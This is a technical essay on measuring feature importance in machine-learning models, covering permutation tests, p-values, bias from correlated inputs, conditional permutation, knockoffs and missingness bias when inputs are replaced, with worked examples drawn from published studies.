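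The other way is to scramble the pixels within a single image, which destroys shapes but keeps every colour and brightness value. This tests only whether the arrangement of the pixels matters. Suppose a network distinguishes day from night by the average brightness of the photograph. Scrambling the pixels would leave its error unchanged, even though the network relies entirely on the image. Exchanging whole images between examples would reveal that reliance by raising the error.

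### Forming a p-value

A score above zero can arise by chance. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a stated assumption, the null hypothesis, is true. For the four-row model, the null hypothesis is that x has no relation to y, so all 24 orders were equally likely. Only the original order gives an error of zero, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04.

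This reasoning requires a model that was fixed before the tester saw the data. A flexible model trained on those same data will find accidental patterns and give useless inputs a positive score. Altmann and colleagues dealt with this in *Permutation importance* (2010). They started from the fact that random forests favour categorical variables with many categories, whether or not they are informative. They shuffle the correct answers rather than an input, which preserves the relations between inputs, then train a new model and record the importance score of every input. Repeating this many times shows what scores each input gets when there is nothing to learn. A variable with many categories will get high scores in these runs too, so its score on the real data has to be higher still to stand out.

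If b of m shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value can be estimated as (b + 1)/(m + 1). The extra 1 counts the real data, which are one of the possible arrangements. Phipson and Smyth (2010) recommend this formula as a safe choice in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, where they show that the simpler estimate, b/m, is usually too small. With 999 shuffles, of which 4 match or beat the real score, the p-value is 5/1,000 = 0.005.

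The difference is tiny when testing one input but serious when testing many. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 of them will beat every shuffle, and b/m gives each of those a p-value of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple testing can remove. With the right formula, the number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be. Testing 200 inputs at an overall level of 0.05 with the simplest correction, which divides 0.05 by 200, requires p-values as low as 0.00025 and therefore at least 3,999 shuffles.

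It may be feasible to train 3,999 forests, but usually not 3,999 large networks. *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* describes a shortcut proposed by Altmann and colleagues, which is to fit a normal, lognormal or gamma distribution to a smaller number of scores from shuffled data and calculate the p-value from its tail. Very small p-values then depend on how well the distribution fits the far tail, where there are few or no observed scores.

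*Detection of independent associations in a large epidemiologic dataset*, which used 999 shuffles of the outcome, states the null hypothesis as the absence of association between a given variable and the outcome. But shuffling the outcome breaks its relation to all the variables at once, so the shuffled data simulate a case in which no variable predicts the outcome. A low p-value shows that an input scored higher than it would in that case. It does not show that the input adds anything to the others. Two identical columns, for example, can both get low p-values.

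A p-value also doesn't measure the size of an effect, and repeating the shuffle can make a trivial effect look certain. *Cancer Stem Cell Markers* reports 30 shuffles for each model and test set, or 5,100 measurements per input. The researchers called an input important if a statistical test found the error ratio to be above 1 with p < 0.01. Shuffles of the same test set under the same model are not independent, and with thousands of them a ratio of 1.001 could pass. The diabetes example uses a more cautious filter. It lists an input only if its mean score exceeds twice the standard deviation across shuffles, and more repeats do not lower that threshold.

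These p-values also assume that the rows are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. Hourly measurements aren't, so shuffling them one by one usually makes the p-value too small. Shuffling them in blocks longer than the time over which they stay correlated reduces the problem.

### Low scores from weak models

A permutation score can only reflect what the model has learned. In the four-row example, x determines y completely. Suppose that training failed and the model always predicts 5, the average of y. Shuffling x then doesn't change the predictions, so the score is zero.

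A model that has learned only part of the relation scores lower. If it computes 4.5 + 0.2x, it has the right average but a slope of 0.2 instead of 2. Its baseline error is 4.05, and its average error over all shuffles is 5.05. The score is therefore 1, a tenth of the perfect model's score on the same data. In general, for a single input and a straight-line relation, the score is twice the product of the model's slope, the true slope and the variance of x.

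The formula also explains negative scores. With a slope of −0.2, the model 5.5 − 0.2x has a baseline error of 6.05, and shuffling lowers it to 5.05 on average. Ignoring x and predicting 5 would give an error of 5. Fisher and colleagues show that when a model does better with an input scrambled, there is often another model that doesn't rely on that input and predicts at least as well. A slightly negative score is usually noise, but one that persists over many shuffles and on new data suggests that the model has learned something false about the input.

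*Conditional permutation importance revisited* states the underlying assumption for random forests. If an input has a relevant relation to the outcome, the trees will have split on it repeatedly, and shuffling it will undo the benefit of those splits. But training may not produce those splits. Csaky also tried to decode inner speech, words that people say silently to themselves, and the results were mostly negative. If a decoder does no better than guessing, shuffling any sensor would barely change its accuracy, so every sensor would score near zero. Those scores would reflect the decoder's failure, so they would not be evidence that the brain regions under the sensors play no part in inner speech.

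## When inputs are correlated

A network that assesses patients from their records might have one column for sex and another for pregnancy. Hooker and Mentch point out that shuffling the pregnancy column makes the network assess pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the network's outputs for them are extrapolations, and part of the rise in error comes from these extrapolations.

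The guesses can account for most of the score. In the earlier example, y was x₁ + x₂ plus noise, the inputs had a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and free shuffling of x₁ raised the correct model's error by 2. Suppose training had instead produced the model x₁ + x₂ + 0.5(x₁ − x₂)². In real examples x₁ and x₂ are close together, so the extra term adds only 0.03 to the average squared error, less than 1% of the variance to be explained. Shuffling x₁ makes the variance of the gap between the inputs ten times larger. The error from the extra term is proportional to the fourth power of the gap, so on average it grows a hundredfold, from 0.03 to 3. This model's permutation score is 4.97, compared with 2 for the correct model, although the two models make almost the same predictions on real data.

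### A simulation with known coefficients

Hooker and Mentch tested how correlation between inputs affects permutation importance in a linear model, a random forest, and a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units. They simulated a target that was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. The coefficients were 1 for x₁ to x₅, 0 for x₆, and 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for x₇ to x₁₀. Each input was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and all were independent except x₁ and x₂, whose correlation was either 0 or 0.9. They trained each model on 2,000 examples, shuffled each input in the training data, ranked the ten importance scores, and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations.

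With independent inputs, all three models ranked the inputs correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network both ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient. They also often ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₉, whose coefficient is larger. This error is sizeable, because scores should grow with the square of the coefficient, so x₉ should have scored 1.44 times as high as x₁.

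The linear model kept the inputs in the correct order. It applies the same coefficient to each input everywhere, so its predictions for unfamiliar combinations continue the straight line it fitted to familiar ones. The true relation was also a straight line, so those predictions were right.

Shuffling gives misleading scores for forests because of how trees divide up the data. Hooker and Mentch simulated a target that depended on x₁ alone, with x₂ as a useless input correlated with it at 0.9. Splitting the examples at x₂ = 0.5 then separates low targets from high ones nearly as well as splitting them at x₁ = 0.5. In a forest where each tree makes a single split, half of them on x₁ and half on x₂, every tree predicts about 0.75 for a real example at (0.9, 0.9), since that is the average target in the upper half. If shuffling x₂ turns the example into (0.9, 0.1), the trees that split on x₂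 predict 0.25 instead, and the forest's average drops to 0.5, so x₂ gets a positive score even though the target doesn't depend on it.

Networks have no such systematic tendency. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data of this kind, the networks' predictions varied much more away from the data than near it. This variation can also raise a score. In another version of the ten-input simulation, Hooker and Mentch varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000. Larger samples removed the bias when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

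Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) argue in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, the journal version of this work, that shuffling "can vastly over-emphasize correlated features", and they recommend alternatives that involve additional modelling.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-input simulation and got a different result for the network. At a correlation of 0.9, the network's scores for x₁ and x₂ stayed close to their values for independent inputs, and only the forest's scores rose. The network's average squared error was about 0.01, which is the variance of the noise, so it had learned the linear relation almost perfectly. Hooker and Mentch also reported ranks, which exaggerate small differences between inputs whose true scores are equal. Both studies found the bias in the forest, but whether a network has it seems to depend on how the network was trained.

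### Why correlated inputs can also score too low

Correlated inputs can also get low scores, because training spreads the model's reliance across inputs that carry the same information. Testers often hear that the scores are low because the model can fall back on the other input when one is shuffled. A trained model can't do this, because its parameters are fixed and it continues to use the shuffled values as if they were correct.

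Either error can occur in the earlier example of two identical columns whose common value is the target. This table adds a third model and a joint shuffle, and all three models make perfect predictions on real data:

| Model | Rise in error, x₁ shuffled | Rise in error, x₂ shuffled | Rise in error, both shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 18 | 8 | 2 |

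The averaging model understates the importance of the information in both columns. With ten identical columns and a coefficient of 0.1 for each, every column would score only 0.02. Many training procedures penalise large coefficients, which favours spreading weight across columns in this way. The model 3x₁ − 2x₂ makes both columns look too important because its large coefficients cancel out only while the columns match.

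Low scores are therefore likely when inputs are near-copies and the model needs only the information they share. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, x₁ and x₂ each had their own effect on the target and there was little noise, so an accurate model had to use both in full. Training was therefore unlikely to spread one input's effect across both, and the main source of error was extrapolation, which raised the scores. A tester who doesn't know which case applies can shuffle the correlated inputs together, since all three models in the table then score 2.

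### Shuffling only what the other inputs can't predict

Grouping doesn't help someone who needs a separate score for each input. Conditional permutation provides one by keeping the shuffled values plausible. The most common version shuffles residuals:

1. Train a second model to predict the input from all the other inputs.
2. Subtract its prediction from the input's actual value in each example. The difference is the residual.
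3. Shuffle the residuals across examples.
4. Add each shuffled residual to the prediction for the example that receives it.
5. Run the original model on the new values and measure how much its error rises.

Consider a shop that opens longer in hot weather. The second model predicts its hours as 9 plus a quarter of an hour for each degree above 20 °C, and the tester swaps the residuals of neighbouring rows:

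| Degrees above 20 °C | Predicted hours | Actual hours | Residual | Shuffled residual | New hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 10.5 |
| 8 | 11 | 11.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 10.5 |
| 16 | 13 | 12.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 13.5 |

With conditional permutation, every day still has hours that roughly suit its temperature, whereas a free shuffle could have given the coolest day 12.5 hours. Conditional permutation also corrects the inflated score in the opening example. The model with the extra term scores 0.38, the same as the correct model, because the gap between x₁ and x₂ stays as small as it is in real data.

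The last row of the shop table still has a flaw, because the shop never opened for as long as 13.5 hours. Borgonovo and colleagues found the same flaw with two inputs that ranged from 0 to 1 and had a correlation of 0.95. Residual shuffling kept most of the new points near the real ones but put some outside the range of the data.

Their remedy is to convert every input to a normal scale before shuffling. The tester replaces each value with the value of the same rank in a standard normal distribution, so the median becomes 0 and a value at the 97.5th percentile becomes about 1.96. After shuffling the residuals on this scale, the tester converts the results back. The new values can't exceed the largest real one, so no day in the shop example could get more than 12.5 hours. Borgonovo and colleagues proved that the new data have the same distribution as the original if the inputs have a "Gaussian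 copula", meaning they are jointly normal after the conversion. Many real inputs don't meet this condition, for example when one input is high at both the lowest and highest values of another.

Residual shuffling also assumes that the deviations are equally large everywhere. If the shop kept strict hours on cool days and irregular hours on hot ones, some cool days would receive a hot day's deviation. In a column with only two values, such as pregnancy, adding a residual to the predicted probability could produce an impossible value such as 0.3. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) avoids both problems by training a random forest to predict the input from the others. The method then draws a real value from the leaves of the forest's trees, which group examples whose other inputs are similar.

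### False positives with deep networks

Chamma and colleagues wanted to control false positives, which are inputs that a test flags as important although they add nothing to the others. A test that flags every input with a p-value below 0.05 should flag about 5% of the inputs that add nothing.

They proved for linear models that free shuffling can fail this standard however large the test set is. Suppose y is x₂ plus noise, and x₁ has no effect on y but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₂. A model trained on limited data might compute 0.1x₁ + 0.91x₂. The errors in its two coefficients nearly cancel because the inputs move together, so its average squared error is only 0.002 above the noise. Shuffling x₁ breaks the cancellation, and the error rises by 0.016. More test data only make the tester more certain that this rise is real. If the inputs were uncorrelated, there would be no cancellation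 to break, and the average rise would be zero even with a wrong coefficient for x₁. Conditional permutation also gives an average rise of zero, because the replacement values of x₁ have the same relation to x₂ as the originals.

Chamma and colleagues then tested deep networks on simulated data with 300 examples and 100 inputs. The inputs formed ten blocks, with correlations of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 within each block, and only five inputs affected the target. As the correlation increased, free shuffling flagged useless inputs as important too often, while residual shuffling kept these errors at the intended rate. The two methods were almost equally good at ranking the relevant inputs above the useless ones. Free shuffling may therefore be adequate for choosing the most promising inputs, but its p-values are unreliable when inputs are correlated.

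Further simulations had 50 inputs with a correlation of 0.8, covered five kinds of relation between inputs and target, and increased the sample from 100 to 1,000 examples. Only residual shuffling kept the false-positive rate at 5% throughout. When a random forest replaced the deep network as the main model, residual shuffling still controlled false positives but found few of the inputs that mattered, because a good second model doesn't compensate for a weak main model.

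Chamma and colleagues also compared the methods on data from 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a British health study. The networks predicted age, mood, cognition and habits from brain scans and social information. The results differed most for age, where conditional permutation rejected 16 of 66 brain measurements that free shuffling had identified as important. Chamma and colleagues attribute the difference to correlations between brain measurements, though they acknowledge that nobody knows the right answer for these data. Most of the inputs they analysed were only weakly correlated, which may explain why the two methods otherwise gave similar results.

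Two highly correlated inputs can both score zero, so a researcher who discarded the 16 brain measurements would need to check that this didn't remove every member of a correlated group.

### Knockoffs and accumulated local effects

A knockoff is a synthetic column with the same statistical relation to the other inputs as the input it replaces. The tester generates it without using the target, so it contains no information about the target that the other inputs lack. Replacing the original input with its knockoff and measuring the rise in error gives another conditional score.

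Good knockoffs are hard to make. Chamma and colleagues warn that even fairly small differences between the distributions of the knockoffs and the real inputs can cause large errors. In their benchmark, an existing knockoff method controlled false positives but found few of the relevant inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues generated knockoffs on the normal scale described above and converted them back. In the ten-input simulation, the resulting scores were close to the true values for the linear model and the network, and varied more for the forest.

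Accumulated local effects avoid impossible combinations by moving each input only a short distance. To compute them for x₁, the tester divides the range of x₁ into narrow intervals. For each example, the tester sets x₁ to the upper and then the lower edge of its interval, keeps the other inputs fixed, and records the difference in the model's output. The tester then averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right, producing a curve showing how the output changes with x₁.

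For the model with the extra term 0.5(x₁ − x₂)², the curve rises by 1.05 between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1, while the correct model's output rises by 1. If the tester instead sets x₁ to 0 and then to 1 in every example, the average output rises by 1.5, because the average includes many combinations of x₁ and x₂ that never occur.

The result is a curve, with no obvious way to turn it into a single score. Borgonovo and colleagues tried two ways. One averages the squared differences within the intervals, but its values and rankings were far from the true ones in the ten-input simulation. The values are too small because the differences shrink as the intervals get narrower. For a straight line with a slope of 1, on an input that ranges from 0 to 1, the score is 0.005 with 10 intervals and 0.00005 with 100. The other method divides each difference by the width of its interval. It gave x₁ and x₂ the same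 importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅ whether or not they were correlated. This is correct for a measure of slope, but the score doesn't measure unique information.

### How much of the score is inflation

Borgonovo and colleagues judged their methods against true scores, which they computed from the total index. Under squared error, a perfect model's conditional score is twice the total index, and its free-shuffling score is twice a related index in which the replacement value doesn't depend on the other inputs. The related index is zero only if the model's output doesn't depend on the input, but the total index can be zero even for an input the model uses, if the other inputs determine its value.

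In the ten-input simulation, the true conditional score of x₁ was 0.1667 when x₁ was independent of x₂ and 0.0332 when their correlation was 0.9. Freely shuffling x₁ gives 0.1667 in both cases, so at a correlation of 0.9 the free score is five times the conditional one. All these scores come from the true formula, which makes no extrapolation errors. A large gap between the two scores is therefore poor evidence of extrapolation, although Borgonovo and colleagues sometimes treat it as a sign of extrapolation.

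Borgonovo and colleagues trained a network on the Boston Housing data, which contain 506 house values and 13 inputs. The free score of one input, RAD (access to highways), was about four times its conditional score. In a linear model, the same ratio would arise without any extrapolation error if the other inputs predicted three quarters of RAD's variance. Borgonovo and colleagues judged the overall effect of extrapolation on the network to be low, and they found little effect on a random forest trained on the same data. The network's most important inputs were RAD, the property tax rate, the number of rooms and a measure of the neighbourhood's social status, with or without the restriction.

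Extrapolation distorted the scores far more in the third model, a linear regression with added products of pairs of inputs. Free shuffling gave the share of land zoned for large plots a score of about 220, while residual shuffling on the normal scale gave it 0.72. Correlation alone could hardly explain a ratio of 300. The variance of the house values is about 84, so a perfect model that received all 13 inputs from the wrong house would have an average squared error of only 169. Yet this regression was the most accurate of the three models on held-out data, with an R² of 0.92. The product terms fitted the real combinations of inputs well but gave absurd results for others. Linear models with product terms don't have the protection from extrapolation that the linear model had in Hooker and Mentch's simulation.

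Knockoffs reduced the score only from 220 to 54. Two remedies for the same problem gave scores that differed by a factor of 75 for one input of one model, and a tester who had tried only knockoffs would still have ranked that input far too high.

Plotting the predictions is a more direct check for extrapolation than comparing scores. When the zoning input was shuffled freely, the regression's predictions had a long tail of extreme values, which mostly disappeared under conditional permutation. Borgonovo and colleagues found the same problem with SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values. For a house with a value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, SHAP attributed 448 to the tax rate. One of the predictions behind that figure was a negative house price, −1,000.

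### When impossible inputs are acceptable

Any input is arguably a fair test if the goal is to learn what a program computes. If changing only the pregnancy column changes the output, the program uses that column, even if the record describes a pregnant man. The forest that split on a useless input did respond to it, so the input's positive score correctly described the forest. Some systems also encounter strange combinations of inputs in use. A broken thermometer can send a weather model a reading of 40 °C in a snowstorm, and free shuffling shows roughly how much that would harm the model's predictions.

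Conditional permutation doesn't measure what such a tester, or the auditor of the lending model, wants to know. Molnar and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, switching to it from free shuffling makes the method fail.

The reply is convincing on whether a model uses an input but weaker on how much, because the size of a free-shuffling score depends on how often the shuffle produces strange combinations and how the model responds to them. The scores of 4.97 and 2 in the opening example both describe the models accurately, but they would mislead anyone who expected the models to behave differently on real data.

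The size of a score also matters when people use it to choose inputs. Hooker and Mentch used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs. Temperature ranked high under free shuffling but low when they retrained the forest after shuffling it. They note that someone using free shuffling to select inputs might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which could have harmed later analysis.

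Conditional methods require a model of the inputs, and that model can be wrong. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the correct conditional score for x₁ is 0.38. If the input model always predicts the average of x₁, residual shuffling becomes free shuffling and the score is 2. If it learns half the true slope, 0.45 instead of 0.9, the score is 0.79. If it memorises the value of x₁ in every example, the residuals are all zero, so shuffling them changes nothing and the score is zero.

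These errors can be hard to notice. A classifier trained to tell the altered rows from real ones can detect a second model that has learned too little, but not one that has memorised the data, because the altered rows are then identical to the real ones. To detect memorisation, the tester has to check the second model's accuracy on examples it wasn't trained on. Chamma and colleagues trained their forests on the test examples themselves and found that tuning them properly, for instance by limiting tree depth, was enough to give accurate p-values.

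The computation required by Chamma and colleagues' method also grows with the square of the number of inputs, because the method trains a separate second model for each input, and that model takes all the other inputs. For a table with 1,000 columns, the tester would have to train 1,000 models with 999 inputs each.

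## Removing an input by replacing it

A permutation test needs a whole dataset, so to find out what a single prediction depends on, testers usually remove part of the input instead. But most networks cannot run with part of the input missing. A convolutional network, for example, slides small filters across an image and needs a value for every pixel. The tester therefore has to choose a replacement value, and that choice can determine the result, as it did with the shop's opening hours.

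Covert and colleagues consider an input removed only when the output no longer depends on the input's original value. A grey square over a dog's face meets this criterion, because the output is the same whatever was underneath. Blurring the face does not, because the output can still depend on whether the blurred face was a dog's or a cat's.

### Choosing the replacement value

Many replacements meet the criterion, and Covert and colleagues order them by how well they fit the data. Their ideal is to average the model's output over all the values that the removed inputs could plausibly have, given the inputs that remain:

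F(x_S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here S is the set of inputs the tester keeps, x_S denotes their values in this example, and X is a random example from the data. If we read a model's output as a probability or an expected value, only this way of removing inputs agrees with both the model and the data distribution under the rules of probability.

With added assumptions, this method can be simplified to need less computation. If the inputs are independent, the plausible values are those found in other examples, so the tester can average the model's output over those values. If the model is also linear, the average output equals the output at the average input, so one run with the mean filled in is enough. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that the two assumptions rarely hold together for the complex models people want to explain.

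Replacing an input with its mean can give badly misleading results when the model is not linear. Suppose a model computes a building's energy use as (t − 15)², where t is the outdoor temperature, and half the days are at 5 °C and half at 25 °C. The output is 100 every day, so averaging the output over the observed temperatures also gives 100, and removing the temperature this way changes nothing. Replacing the temperature with its mean of 15 °C gives an output of 0, which makes the temperature seem to account for the entire output.

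| Replacement | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or black | Zero means that nothing is there | Zero may be an extreme value, or a meaningful one |
| Mean | The inputs are independent and the model is linear | The mean may be a value that never occurs |
| Noise | Random values carry no information | The model may respond to the unfamiliar texture |
| Blur | The information is in the fine detail | Colours and large shapes remain |
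| Mask token (a symbol that stands for a missing word) | Training taught the model what the symbol means | To other models it is just a strange word |
| Average over plausible values | The tester knows how the inputs depend on one another | It is expensive, and can credit inputs that the model ignores |
| Generated fill-in | A second model can produce realistic content without the removed information | The second model may add new evidence or restore the old |

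Even "zero" is ambiguous for images. Many programs rescale each colour channel before the network receives it, by subtracting the channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Mask What Matters* (2026) shows that black then becomes minus the mean divided by the standard deviation. If the mean is 120 and the standard deviation is 60, black is −2, and zero is the mean colour. A tester who writes zeros into the rescaled image and reports "black patches" has therefore misreported the test, because the patches are the mean colour.

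The mean colour of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a brownish grey. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses it as one of several fills, but notes that a flat block of colour is unlike any region of a real photograph. Blurring avoids the flat block, but it usually preserves the region's average colour and, near the edge, mixes in content from outside the region. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compares eleven fills, including the median colour of the dataset, shuffled pixels, and a scrambled version of the image's frequencies.

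Generated fill-ins look the most natural, but they can make the test misleading. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025) reports that earlier image-filling models often add new objects, or rebuild the removed one by following the outline of the hole. If such a model puts another dog into a dog-shaped hole, the classifier will still output "dog", and the tester will wrongly conclude that the classifier did not rely on the dog. The tester should look at the filled images before trusting the scores, and should average over several fill-ins, because each is only one sample of what could plausibly fill the hole.

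The fill can also change whether the parts of the input that are kept appear sufficient. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) searches for the parts of an image that suffice to preserve a network's internal representation of it. Across ten images, keeping the same parts gave representations with an average similarity to the originals of 0.740 when the rest of the image was grey and 0.918 when it was blurred. The search had used the blurred fill, so the selected pixels were enough only in combination with the colours and large shapes that blurring leaves behind.

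Covert and colleagues found that the choice of replacement can determine which explanation method scores better in a comparison. They ranked the pixels of 100 handwritten digits by Shapley values twice, once replacing missing pixels with zeros and once using a surrogate, a second network trained to reproduce the original's predictions from incomplete images. They then deleted pixels in order of importance and measured the loss, where a larger loss meant a better ranking. When deleted pixels were set to zero, the loss was 10.3 for the ranking based on zeros and 4.4 for the one based on the surrogate. When the surrogate handled the deletions instead, the losses were 0.5 and 3.2. Checking an explanation with the same replacement that produced it therefore gives little evidence that the explanation is correct.

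### Missingness bias

Some replacements push the predictions towards particular answers. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this effect in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and passed the results to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. When half of each image was blacked out, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network seemed to be responding to the pattern of black squares, which looks a little like a crossword, instead of what was left of the picture.

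The predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least prominent patches first. Once a quarter of the image was missing, most new predictions bore little relation to the original ones. Filling the patches with the mean colour or with random colours gave similar results. Blurring them reduced the bias, but people could still roughly identify the subjects of fully blurred photographs, so some of the improvement may have come from removing less information.

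This bias can make an explanation useless. LIME, a popular attribution method, scores image regions by blanking many random combinations of them and fitting a linear model to the resulting outputs. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, and the top-scoring regions for different colours agreed hardly more than random selections would. They also blanked the regions that various explanations ranked highest and measured how quickly the predictions changed. Random rankings changed them about as quickly as LIME's did.

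Their alternative was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Because a transformer can process any number of tokens, the tester can delete the tokens for some patches instead of painting over those patches. The transformer's predictions stayed spread across the classes, and when a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. In a separate test on 21,634 photographs containing people, removing the people affected the transformer's predictions for the other objects less than it affected ResNet-50's.

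Deleting tokens accounted for only part of the improvement. The transformer also had much less bias than ResNet-50 when Jain and colleagues blacked out patches instead, although deleting the tokens reduced the bias further. Training ResNet-50 on blanked images reduced its bias too.

Jain and colleagues measured the bias by how unevenly the predictions spread over the classes and by how many of them changed. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use a single number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

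Missingness bias = Σ_c P_blanked(c) × ln( P_blanked(c) / P_clean(c) )

P_clean(c) is the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class c, and P_blanked(c) is the same share for blanked inputs. Suppose a classifier labels half of the clean scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but labels 10% of the blanked scans "tumour" and 90% "healthy". The bias is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) = −0.161 + 0.529, or about 0.37 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Exchanging the two distributions would give 0.51 nats, so their order matters.

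The formula compares only totals, so it can miss large changes. If blanking changed 25 of 50 tumour predictions to healthy and 25 of 50 healthy predictions to tumour, the split would still be 50/50 and the divergence would be zero, even though half the predictions had changed.

The divergence can also suggest a bias where none exists. Suppose 80% of patients are healthy and a perfect classifier receives completely blank scans. Its best guess is "healthy" every time, which gives a divergence of ln(1/0.8) = 0.22. That shift comes from the loss of information, not the colour of the blank. To separate the two causes, the tester has to blank regions that should not matter.

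### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues blacked out irrelevant regions of a brain scan that a vision transformer had correctly classified as showing a tumour. The model's answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Predictions also shifted towards "healthy" across the dataset, even when the researchers spared the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

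Sridhar and colleagues propose correcting the model's outputs without changing the model. The correction applies to the logits, the raw scores for each class before the model converts them into probabilities. If z is the list of logits, the corrected list is Wz + b, where W is a square table of constants and b is a list of offsets. To find W and b, they blank random parts of many inputs and minimise the log loss between the corrected prediction for each blanked input and the class the original model predicted for the intact input. The brain scans have four classes, so the correction has only 16 + 4 = 20 constants. Because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, they recommend fitting a separate correction for each missing fraction.

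They tested the method on eight medical datasets:

| Data | Model | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, chest X-rays, microscope images of breast tissue | Vision transformer | Black patches |
| Two sets of medical questions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model | A nonsense word |
| Three tables of patient measurements | XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees | The column's mean |

The correction reduced the divergence from 0.170 to 0.009 on one of the image datasets and from 0.102 to 0.00002 on one of the tables. It often did better than fine-tuning the whole model on blanked inputs, though fine-tuning was best for the brain scans, with a divergence of 0.0007. Part of the advantage came from fitting a separate correction for each fraction, since a single correction for all fractions usually did worse than fine-tuning.

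These results also weaken the case for models designed to handle missing inputs. Making the transformer ignore the blanked patches, as Jain and colleagues did, lowered the divergence on the same image dataset only to 0.150. XGBoost's built-in treatment of missing values increased the bias on two of the three tables.

Whether a result from the corrected model also holds for the original depends on the claim. Suppose the original model's score for "tumour" exceeds its score for "healthy" by 1.5 on a clean scan. Blanking an irrelevant corner lowers this margin to −0.5, and blanking the tumour lowers it to −3.5. A correction that adds 2 to the margin of every blanked scan raises these values to 1.5 and −1.5, so blanking the corner now has no effect and blanking the tumour lowers the margin by 3. The difference between the two effects was also 3 before the correction, so the conclusion that the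 tumour matters more than the corner applies to the original model too.

However, the original model still predicts "healthy" when the corner is black. If a hospital's scanner sometimes produces black corners, this is a real fault, and a tester who looked only at the corrected scores would miss it. Besides adding a constant, a full correction can also mix the scores of different classes, and so change which region appears most important.

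Sridhar and colleagues always fit the correction to match the prediction for the clean scan, even when the random blanking covers the tumour. The fit therefore favours corrections that restore the answer "tumour" after the evidence for it has been removed, which could make the model seem to rely on the tumour less than it does.

Sridhar and colleagues report that LIME and SHAP explained the corrected brain-scan model better. When they kept only the top-ranked regions, its confidence fell less than the uncorrected model's did. But its confidence also fell less when they removed those regions. A model whose confidence was less sensitive to blanking would produce both results even if the rankings were no better, so the results are weak evidence that the rankings improved. A tester who uses the correction should report both the corrected and uncorrected scores. The method also requires access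 to the logits, which companies that offer a model over the internet do not always provide.

### When one input is enough, or two are needed

Removing inputs one at a time can mislead even with a perfect replacement value. Suppose a scan contains two shadows. One model outputs 1 if it detects either shadow, and another outputs 1 only if it detects both:

| Shadows left in the scan | Output if either is enough | Output if both are needed |
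|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second | 1 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the first model, removing either shadow alone has no effect, so a tester who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, but removing both lowers the output by 1. In the second model, removing either shadow or both lowers the output by 1, so the separate effects add up to twice the combined effect.

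Correlated inputs caused similar discrepancies in the earlier examples. Here the discrepancy comes from how the model combines the shadows, so it can occur even if the shadows are unrelated in the data, and no choice of replacement value can fix it.

Shapley values correctly add up to 1, but they are the same for the two models, which work in opposite ways. In the first model, the method gives all the credit to the shadow it reveals first, and in the second, to the shadow it reveals last. Averaging over both orders gives each shadow a score of 0.5 in both models.

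To tell the models apart, the tester can also start from a blank scan and add one shadow at a time. Either shadow alone raises the first model's output to 1, but neither alone changes the second model's output. With two shadows, removing and adding them covers all four combinations in the table. Twenty regions have more than a million combinations, so the tester has to group regions or sample combinations at random.

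The either-or problem arose in Covert and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits. When they used the surrogate to remove one pixel at a time, the loss barely changed, and the resulting map of important pixels was mostly noise. They attribute this to pixels being strongly correlated. Starting with no pixels and adding one at a time gave a map much closer to the one from Shapley values.

### Relying on something that is absent

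A handwritten 4 often differs from a 9 mainly in the gap at the top. In the digit images, empty pixels have the value zero, so replacing the gap with zeros changes nothing. Covert and colleagues found that this replacement always gave empty pixels an importance score of zero, even where they were highly informative. To test whether a network relies on the gap, a researcher has to close it with nonzero pixels.

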